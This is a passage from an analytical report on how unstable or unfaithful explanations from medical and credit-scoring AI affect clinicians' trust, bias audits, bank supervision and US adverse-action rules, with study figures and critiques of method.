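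When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passage of the question behind each reasoning step, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The removals did slightly more harm than good, lowering overall accuracy by 1 to 5 points. The paper's claim that they helped more often than they harmed is misleading because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT initially had only eight wrong answers.

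In a larger study, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) measured how much the reasons vary. They put 150 MedQA questions to six models, ten times each. They also reworded each question three times and, in a separate test, removed the concepts the model had cited.

| Model | Same answer in repeated runs | Overlap of cited concepts | Same answer after rewording | Removals that changed the answer |
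|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 96% | 0.07 | 90% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 0.13 | 84% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 0.11 | 86% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 0.06 | 86% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 0.03 | 70% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | 0.03 | 49% | 28% |

Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index. Two lists of five concepts with one in common score 1/9, or 0.11, so two runs of the same model typically shared about one concept or none. The index may exaggerate the change, since it could count "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts. Comparing the whole explanations by meaning gave much higher scores, between 0.66 and 0.89, but any two texts about the same patient will be fairly similar. The true variation probably lies between the two measures.

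Rewording a case sometimes changed the diagnosis as well. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for one of three rewordings of a case about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. As printed in the paper, that rewording replaces the jaw and palate details with "distinct facial features", so it may have lost information that mattered.

The removal results are less alarming than Bolla and colleagues suggest. Only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed, and the share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Easy questions often contain several signs that point to the same answer, so removing one rarely changes it, while an uncertain answer can change for almost any reason. This may explain the gap, which Bolla and colleagues call a "correctness paradox"; they suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them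 afterwards. OpenBioLLM departed from its usual answer in about 27% of runs with nothing removed, close to the 28% it showed after removals. If the removal test used the same random sampling, chance alone could account for OpenBioLLM's score.

In the newborn's case, Bolla and colleagues also count "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts whose removal changed the answer. Both appear to be the model's conclusions, not facts about the baby, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. They acknowledge that their test measures only how outputs respond to changes, not how the model works internally. Their evidence that reasons vary between runs is therefore stronger than their evidence that most reasons are irrelevant.

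### The dermatology experiments

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how written reasons affect the people who read them. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction alone or with one of three explanations. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

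| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons increased both the benefit of good advice and the damage from bad advice, as automation bias would. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. After statistical adjustment, the extra damage from bad advice was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so it could be small.

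These reasons had little chance of being faithful because GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote them to justify predictions made by the separate classifier. When the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's text included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's reasons rarely contained invented signs but often relied on ambiguous ones.

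In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each photograph. The AI's help raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points. Written reasons gave the smallest gain, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

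That may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the headline suggests. The physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so wrong advice could not lower it by much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. This definition has a similar problem, because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and a physician with 11.5% accuracy would probably have missed all of those cases without any AI.

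Even experienced physicians deferred to the AI. The share of deferential physicians rose when the AI's suggestion came before their own judgement, and it rose most, by 19 percentage points, when the suggestion came with written reasons. But written reasons also brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

### Deference to displayed reasoning

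In a conceptual paper with no new data, Lack and colleagues suggest why displayed reasoning might have this effect. They think that steps phrased like a person's thoughts make a system seem capable of judgement. This alone would not cause deference, since people don't trust every thinking person to calculate a drug dose. The user must also believe that the system knows better, which she may infer from the reputation of computers for precision and objectivity. She may then replace her own weighing of the evidence with the system's conclusion, instead of adding that conclusion to the evidence.

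Lack and colleagues cite a study in children's medicine in which an explanation conflicted with known medical facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons.

This recommendation goes further than the evidence, and discouraging step-by-step reasons could make diagnoses less accurate. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the radiology experiment that favoured such reasons, in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

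Part of the 7.2 points came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out the steps and 75% when it did not. Step-by-step reasons kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists catch the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the short output. They were also about as likely to follow the diagnosis when the explanation was correct as when it was wrong.

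### Reasons that a clinician can check

A clinician looking at a heat map can judge only whether the highlighted area looks sensible. Written reasons can include claims she can look up, such as that the patient's lactate has doubled since morning and that a named guideline recommends antibiotics. If the claims are true and relevant, she has her own grounds for acting, and whether the model used them matters less to her.

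Language models' better diagnoses tend to come with better reasons. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models' explanations on whether they used the relevant patient data and matched an expert panel's reasoning. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the correlation between the reasoning and diagnosis scores was 0.85. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, since an argument for the wrong disease can hardly match the panel's argument for the right one. The scores measure the quality of the reasons, not whether they reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. Even so, a doctor who recognises a bad argument has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

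Sources make a language model's reasons easier to check. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) describes a system that retrieves passages from Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site. A radiologist answered questions much more accurately with the retrieved passages than without them. One radiologist is very little evidence, but the result fits with *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), which found that physicians were often sceptical of language models because they could not see how the models had obtained their evidence.

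Checking takes time, though. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) note in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that physicians remain accountable for AI-written text, so they must review it even when it is good. They propose extra checks for the findings where a mistake would be most dangerous. All three are affiliated with the company healthPrecision, and their paper presents a design without testing it.

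Citations protect patients only if someone checks them. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked on a link to verify them. Doctors probably check more often when a patient's treatment depends on it, but they can check only what the text contains. The doctor who mentioned a possible embolism could confirm the fast breathing and low oxygen in the patient's chart without learning that her own remark had changed the diagnosis.

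## How clinicians respond when explanations conflict

Researchers know much more about how often explanations conflict than about how clinicians respond to the conflicts. In the most direct study, intensive-care staff saw conflicting explanations of correct alerts and were mostly untroubled. Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. The evidence that wrong predictions damage trust is stronger than the evidence that unstable explanations do.

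### Interviews with intensive-care staff

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. Half of them had more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used decision support, none of it AI-based, and the other three still worked with paper charts.

Each participant looked at two patients on a prototype alert, which predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will set off the hospital's early warning system. For each patient, the screen listed the three most important inputs according to one explanation method, and then the three most important according to another. The model's predictions were correct for both patients, but the explanations differed:

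- For the first patient, Method 1 put the vital sign that set off the alarm at the top of its list. Method 2 left it out altogether.
- For the second patient, both methods listed the vital sign that set off the alarm, but at different ranks.

The researchers appear to have judged the explanations by whether they named this vital sign. That tests how well an explanation fits what happened to the patient, not whether it is faithful to the model. The model predicts hours before the alarm and may have relied on other readings, so the list that left out the vital sign could have been the faithful one.

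Rahman and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies were not a major concern as long as the alerts were accurate. Six participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what is wrong with the patient is the staff's job. Three participants pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. This is sensible for a deterioration alert, since a nurse who goes to the bedside will check the patient's breathing and blood pressure whichever one the explanation lists first.

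These numbers count the participants who raised a point at least once, so the other eight did not necessarily disagree with the six. The main conclusion therefore depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the interviews. A senior doctor, one of the three who saw no problem with conflicting explanations, also said that information out of context could be enough "to make me less certain".

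The paper's abstract says clinicians tolerate conflicting explanations if the prediction is accurate, but its conclusion says they do so if the explanations are consistent with their own mental model. Twelve participants linked their trust to this kind of consistency. A senior neonatal doctor preferred Method 2 because "it fits with my ground truth". The paper does not specify which patient the doctor was discussing, but if it was the first, the doctor preferred the list that left out the crucial vital sign.

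Some data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study chose explanations by intuition. A doctor who similarly keeps only the explanation that fits their view may discard the one that would have revealed a mistake. However, four participants said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

### What the interviews could not test

Both predictions were correct, but staff on a real ward cannot know whether an alert is correct when it arrives, and many are false alarms. Clinicians who tolerate conflicting explanations for a correct alert might treat such conflict as a reason to ignore an alert they doubt. They might also overlook the conflict and act on a false alarm.

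Participants saw the two lists together, which made the conflict obvious. A hospital screen would more often show one list, so staff would notice a later change only if they remembered the earlier list. The interviews were online, lasted an hour at most and used a desktop prototype, so participants had not used the alert for weeks or during a busy shift. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype may have limited how realistically participants could think about the cases. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study that produced the tool, and they recruited participants partly through clinical collaborators.

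### Where the claim about lost trust comes from

Rahman and colleagues open their abstract with the claim that discrepancies between explanations can undermine trust and lead to poor clinical decisions. In their introduction, they cite technical studies showing that explanation methods disagree, but write that little is known about how clinicians respond. The opening claim is therefore an inference, and their interviews give it little support.

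Bove and colleagues say that users in several studies found conflicting explanations confusing, and that this confusion lowered their trust and led them to reject the system or choose between explanations in questionable ways. They cite a 2022 study by Okeson and colleagues for the confusion. But the data scientists surveyed by Krishna and colleagues, who had met such conflicts in their own work, often chose a favourite method and carried on.

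The inference also depends on the assumption that explanations increase trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes this as the "explainability-trust hypothesis", which many studies adopt without testing. If explanations were the main source of clinicians' trust, conflicting explanations should destroy much of it. But if clinicians trust an alert mainly because past alerts have usually been right, a conflict should matter less.

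### Experiments on inconsistent explanations

The closest test of changing explanations used lay people. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked online participants to make a series of decisions with AI advice. Halfway through, they updated the model so that its explanations changed slightly for some participants and greatly for others. The model's recommendations were the same for everyone, so differences between the groups had to come from the explanations.

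In one experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, which most people know little about. In the other, they predicted whether borrowers would default, a task where most people have some idea of what should matter. Participants in both experiments noticed that the explanations had changed, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people followed the advice.

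Participants' stated trust did change in the loan experiment, depending on whether the new explanations fitted their prior knowledge better or worse than the old ones. This resembles the neonatal doctor's preference. An update could therefore increase trust by replacing a faithful but surprising explanation with a familiar but less faithful one.

The result may not apply in hospitals. The explanations were simplified, participants saw only one change, and a model update is a good reason for explanations to change. A nurse who gets two different lists for the same patient from the same version of the software has no such reason to accept the difference.

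In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions within a single written explanation. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on the chatbot, whether its answer was right or wrong. But participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent.

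This suggests that people can use inconsistency as a warning, but the evidence is limited. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictions also accompanied wrong answers, so the result does not show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer. Two contradictory statements are also easier to recognise as a problem than two differing lists of inputs, which can both be correct.

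Unfaithful explanations, which match the model poorly, can also lower trust when users have no other explanation to compare them with. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with classifiers of different accuracy. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, unfaithful explanations lowered users' stated trust, while faithful ones had no significant effect. When it was right 3% of the time, explanations made no difference. When it was right 97% of the time, adding an explanation lowered stated trust to a similar level whether or not the explanation was faithful, but users followed the classifier's advice more often when the explanation was faithful.

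### When clinicians look at explanations

Clinicians can notice a conflict only if they read the explanations. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians. They showed participants a mock-up that rated the risk that a patient's treatment would fail to control the virus and used LIME to explain the rating. One participant said they would open the explanation if the AI's rating differed from their own, but otherwise "I don't know that I would click". This saves time, but a clinician who made the same mistake as the model would not examine the explanation.

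Some of the HIV staff also wanted to use the explanation to choose what to do. One participant would focus on a patient's transport problems if they accounted for half of the risk. Another imagined asking a social worker to find housing if homelessness accounted for a large enough share. An unstable explanation matters more here than in intensive care, where a nurse would go to the same patient whichever list appeared. If a second run of LIME gave more weight to drug use than to housing, the patient might be referred to a different service. The mock-up showed fixed explanations, so participants did not encounter this problem. A high score for housing also would not prove that finding the patient a home would lower the risk.

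In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart specialists and other clinicians three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. The explanations were SHAP scores, a table of counterfactuals, and a simple rule from a method called Anchors. Twelve participants ranked SHAP first. Eight wanted to combine methods, typically using SHAP for a quick overview and the others for predictions that seemed doubtful.

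Some clinicians misread the explanations even when they saw several. One cardiologist concluded from the counterfactual table that raising haemoglobin would reduce the risk more than lowering NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. Another thought the same table confirmed that NT-proBNP was the key driver, as this cardiologist had expected and had seen in the SHAP scores. Six participants initially mistook the table's separate scenarios for changes over time. If a hospital adds a second explanation method for comparison, staff may therefore see agreement where there is none.

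Clinicians in all these studies expected their trust to depend on experience with the tool. Five of the German participants said that building trust takes a long time and continuous use, and one of the HIV clinicians wanted to try the tool alongside normal practice before relying on it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found that Danish psychologists first tried to make sense of a tool's output, then considered the risks, and only then decided when to rely on it. They trusted it only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview.

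Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen how well it performs. If they are right, unstable explanations would damage trust most in the first weeks, and experienced users would be less likely to notice them. But this conclusion comes from single interviews about prototypes, and none of these studies followed clinicians over their first year with a tool.

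### Trust after visible errors

The effect of wrong predictions is better documented. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. According to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, physicians and patients also tend to tolerate errors by AI less than errors by human physicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites two in which trust fell sharply after people saw a tool's errors, although the tool still performed as well as expected.

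Trust can apparently survive repeated use when a model's advice is accurate. In an experiment reported in *it seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate model. With the more accurate model, people did not rely on the advice less as the cases went on, and their stated trust increased.

It is less clear whether clinicians would treat a changed explanation as an error. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) set out to test whether the consistency of explanations over time affects trust, and reports that trust fell when users saw the model behave wrongly. A nurse who knows that SHAP draws random samples might ignore a change in the list, while one who believes the list records the model's reasoning might conclude that the whole alert is unreliable.

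### Three possible outcomes for one patient

Suppose that the ward patient has a blood clot in her lung and the alert correctly rates her at high risk. At 2 p.m. the screen lists lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure. At 2.20 p.m. her readings and her score are the same, but the software has drawn a new background sample and now lists respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and heart rate. Her care could then go in three directions:

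| What the staff do | What happens to the patient | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They see only the first list and trust it | The doctor takes the raised lactate as a sign of sepsis and is slow to look for a clot | Moderate, but indirect |
| They notice the change and check | The doctor examines her again and orders a scan that finds the clot | Weak |
| They have seen many such changes and now ignore the alerts | Nobody comes until she collapses | Weak for unstable explanations, stronger for wrong predictions |

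The first outcome is that clinicians don't notice the instability, which can easily happen because a single list gives no sign that another run would have produced a different one. The SHAP experiments showed that such differences are common in some datasets, and in the trials with faulty advice, explanations seldom helped clinicians recognise that the advice was wrong. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports that when a medical model was wrong, people's confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation they received.

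Knowledge of the subject offers some protection. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew the answer to a question could judge the AI's answer without help. For people who could not answer immediately, a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful type of explanation tested. A junior doctor with an unfamiliar patient is probably closer to the second group. But none of these studies measured whether clinicians make worse decisions because they saw one list instead of another, so the evidence that they do is indirect.

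Rahman and colleagues believe that discrepancies encouraged their participants to examine the output more critically, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that lay people can respond the same way. But what clinicians say in an interview may not match what they do on a ward. The intensive care physicians in the eye-tracking experiment gave explanations no more attention when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* is slightly more encouraging. Clinicians who found explanations helpful became more confident in some cases and less confident in others, though explanations did not significantly change their reliance or stated trust overall.

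Even if clinicians notice that an explanation has changed, they may not be able to tell from this whether the alert is right. Bove and colleagues mention proposals to use disagreement between explanations as a measure of uncertainty. This works only if explanations vary more when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the list changes for 30% of the patients who will deteriorate and 40% of those who will not. At eCARTv5's moderate threshold in the Yale data, 173 of every 1,000 high scores came before a deterioration. The list would change for 52 of these and for 331 of the other 827. A patient whose list had changed would have a 13.6% chance of deteriorating (52 out of 383), compared with 17.3% for all high scores. This difference is too small to justify ignoring the alert, and staff would have 383 changed lists to look into.

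In the example, the check helps for another reason. The doctor already accepts that the patient is ill, and the second list makes her reconsider the cause. Reading the patient's chart could do the same, unless the first list had already convinced her that it was sepsis.

People lose trust in tools that make visible mistakes, and Rahman and colleagues' participants warned that too many false alarms would have this effect. There is much weaker evidence that unstable explanations alone would make clinicians abandon a tool. Unfaithful explanations lowered stated trust in one of the experiments with laypeople, but in Wang and Yin's experiments people followed the advice about as often after the explanations changed as before.

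On a ward, it would be hard to tell whether staff ignore alerts because the explanations keep changing or because too many alerts are false. A nurse who has answered many false alarms may cite the changing explanations as another reason to ignore the software, although she would have stopped responding anyway. Before a hospital blames the explanations, it should check how often the alerts have been right and whether they reached staff in time to help.

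## What unstable explanations do to oversight in healthcare and finance

A nurse who doubts the reasons given for an alert can examine the patient, but hospital committees, bank examiners and courts usually have only records. They may read an explanation as evidence of how the model behaves, and that evidence is weak if another run would have given a different explanation. How much this matters depends on what the overseer has to decide, and it matters most where the law entitles someone to reasons, as when a US lender refuses credit.

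### Approving a system

Before a bank or hospital installs a model, someone has to judge whether it will work on cases unlike those in the validation data. If an explanation shows that a credit model relies mainly on missed payments and existing debt, a committee may infer that the model has learned something true about borrowers and will work for new ones. But retraining the same network with another random seed can produce an equally accurate model that relies on other inputs, so the committee may be approving the model for reasons that will no longer apply after the next update.

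Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) tested the stability of explanations on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Their study, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, is a Bank of England working paper and does not state the Bank's policy. They trained many neural networks on the same data, varying the random seed and settings such as network size, and explained each one with a version of SHAP built for neural networks. Among the networks with a test accuracy above 78%, the customer's latest repayment status was the most important input in 34% and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important input in 9% or 12% of them (the paper gives both figures). Logistic regression gave almost the same weights every time.

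These results probably exaggerate the problem for a well-trained model. About 78% of the customers repaid, so a model that predicted repayment for everybody would have been about 78% accurate. The researchers' cut-off for good performance therefore included networks that may have learned too little to have any sound basis for their predictions. The stability of logistic regression is also unsurprising, because its training normally has a single best solution on data like these, and the researchers varied only the search method and the penalties on large weights.

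The paper's headline comparison is also hard to interpret. Predictions scored 73.9 for similarity between models and explanations scored 52.8, but the researchers rescaled each measure separately, setting the least similar pair of models to 0 and the most similar to 100, so the two scores are not on a common scale. The broader finding still agrees with Brunet and colleagues' experiments, which changed only the random seed and produced different reasons for the same borrowers.

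A lender's commercial aims can make explanations less stable. A default on a $50,000 loan costs much more than one on a $500 loan, and some lenders train cost-sensitive models, which give expensive mistakes more weight. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, compared these models with ordinary ones on four public credit datasets. The cost-sensitive models saved money, but their SHAP and LIME explanations were significantly less stable. One of the measures was the coefficient of variation:

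$$\text{coefficient of variation} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of an input's importance}}{\text{average importance}}$$

An input whose importance averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.25, while an input with the same spread but an average of 1 point scores 1. The researchers also compared rankings of the inputs and resampled the data to change the proportion of defaulters. Instability was worst in imbalanced data, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, possibly because a few large defaults dominate the training and the results depend heavily on which ones are in the sample.

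Lending and medical data are normally imbalanced, since most borrowers repay and most patients do not deteriorate. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) found that this imbalance can make SHAP explanations unreliable in clinical data as well, and that medical researchers have often used SHAP without adjusting for it.

The stability of an explanation also depends on the type of model and the settings of the explanation method. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a stability index on which higher scores mean more stable explanations. For LIME explanations on the German Credit data, a random forest scored 0.791 and LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, scored 0.636. On data about telephone customers, all four types of model scored between 0.80 and 0.83, so a committee cannot assume that a result from one dataset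 holds for another. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) applied LIME to a credit model that had correctly classified an Italian borrower as a good risk. With suitable settings, LIME consistently pointed to his credit bureau score and his lack of unpaid instalments. With a poor choice of kernel width and penalty, it gave a different explanation each time it was run.

### What bank supervisors ask for

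On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, supersedes a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn at the same time, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

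The new guidance divides validation into three parts: checking that a model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. Explanations are mostly relevant to the design check. When theory is of little help, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. They don't set a test in that passage for whether an interpretability measure produces the same result when repeated. A bank will not face criticism just for departing from the guidance, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

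The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, but KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including these. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The framework creates no new requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary from run to run. A SHAP list for an ordinary credit model can also vary from run to run, even though the model's output does not.

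Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss the same difficulty for supervisors worldwide in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They list instability and inaccuracy among the weaknesses of current explanation methods. They still think supervisors may have to accept some hard-to-explain models, provided that these perform better and the bank manages the risks. They suggest tighter limits on models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A supervisor could restrict complex AI to certain types of exposure or set a minimum for the calculated capital.

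This is a sensible way to manage a bank's own losses, because a floor limits them whether or not anyone understands the model, but it doesn't tell a refused applicant why the model scored her as it did.

Supervisors also have to watch the market as a whole. Kumar and colleagues trained networks to predict share returns for 75 large British companies, using data from before the 2007–08 financial crisis, and tested them before and during it. On average, each network's predictions closely matched those of 24% of the others before the crisis and 59% during it. The explanations remained less alike than the predictions. A supervisor who compared only the explanations might have inferred that the models followed different strategies and would not all sell at once. Real banks' models may vary more, since the researchers built all the networks themselves from the same data, but the example gives supervisors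 a good reason to compare models' predictions before comparing their explanations.

### Auditing for bias

An auditor may read explanations for signs that a model treats two groups differently. If a woman and a man with similar finances receive different reasons for a refusal, the auditor may suspect that the model treated them differently. The auditor may also conclude that the model ignores sex if it never appears near the top of the list of reasons.

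Random variation in explanations makes comparisons between individual files less reliable. In one of the credit datasets that Hwang and colleagues tested, repeated SHAP runs often ranked different inputs first for the same borrower. With a similar model, an auditor comparing pairs of men and women with identical records could expect the top input to differ in many pairs, even if the model ignored sex.

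Averages over many files are more dependable. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of ranking income first, for men and women alike. In two groups of 2,000 applicants, the share with income first would usually be within two percentage points of 30%, so a ten-point gap between the groups would need a cause other than chance. But averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as the shift in every woman's scores that a mostly male reference population could cause.

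Retraining creates another problem for auditors. In the Taiwanese data, an auditor would have raised an alarm after examining one of the networks in which sex came first, but not after examining most of the others. Either conclusion could be right about the network examined, but neither would describe the next one the bank trained. A provider that is free to choose among explanations can also choose a favourable one.

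The auditor can answer many questions about bias without an explanation. She can change the sex on an application and see whether the prediction changes, or compare approval and default rates between groups. The first test detects direct use of sex but misses proxies, inputs such as shopping habits that can stand in for it. Comparing rates can reveal a proxy's effect but does not identify the proxy.

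A recent change in US law may make auditors more dependent on knowing which inputs a model uses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group, whatever the lender intended. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes the rule of 22 April 2026 that removed disparate impact from the regulation. Lenders still may not use neutral criteria as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group.

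A gap in approval rates is therefore no longer enough under Regulation B. An investigator has to find out what caused the gap and whether the lender intended it, and an unstable explanation could hide a proxy or point to the wrong one. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the rule, in effect since 21 July, does not change state laws or the Fair Housing Act, under which disparate impact still applies to mortgages. The rule may not last. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in court on 29 October. Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, is one of two representing them.

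### Reviewing a harmful decision

Suppose the ward patient with a blood clot in her lung collapses. At 2 p.m. the alert had listed lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure, and the doctor had treated her for sepsis. Three weeks later, a hospital committee reviews why the software raised the alarm and whether the doctor responded reasonably to what she saw.

The committee asks the data team to run the explanation again. The new list contains respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and heart rate, which fits a clot better. One member infers that the software gave a useful warning and the doctor missed it. But the doctor never saw that list, and several things could have changed since the alert:

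| What changed | How it could happen | What the new list explains |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data | A nurse entered the 1.40 p.m. oxygen reading at 2.30 p.m. | Information the model did not have at 2 p.m. |
| Model | The supplier updated it the following week | A model that was not in use that day |
| Background sample | The software drew another 100 patients | The same alert, compared with other patients |
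| Settings | The hospital changed its reference population | The same alert, answering a different question |

The committee has to separate the question of what the doctor saw from the question of whether the list was a good account of the model's calculation. A saved copy of the screen would answer the first, which is what matters for judging her conduct. To answer the second, the data team would need the original model, data and settings so that it could run the explanation many times. If lactate appeared in the top three in 55 runs out of 100, the committee should conclude that its place on the doctor's screen was largely a matter of chance.

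Saving the random seed would let the team reproduce the original list exactly, which would help settle a dispute about what was on the screen. The committee could still misread a perfect match as proof that lactate was one of the main factors in the model's output. Even a stable and faithful list would not prove that the doctor had read it, or that it influenced her.

Bank examiners face a similar problem when an AI agent makes a harmful payment. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that the framework mentions keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. For a language model, those records would have to include the text it produced at the time, because asking it again may produce different reasons.

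### The reasons a US lender must give

Hospital committees and auditors choose to consult explanations, but ECOA requires a US lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms to give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

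The law requires what AI researchers call faithfulness, so a plausible reason that played no part in the score does not meet the standard. The circular gives two purposes for the notices, and an inaccurate reason defeats both. The notices help prevent and expose discrimination by making lenders account for their decisions, and they show applicants how to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

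The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant. A lender must therefore choose a few of a model's many inputs to name, and if the ranking of those inputs is unstable, small changes in it can change the reasons the applicant receives.

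### How a score becomes a reason code

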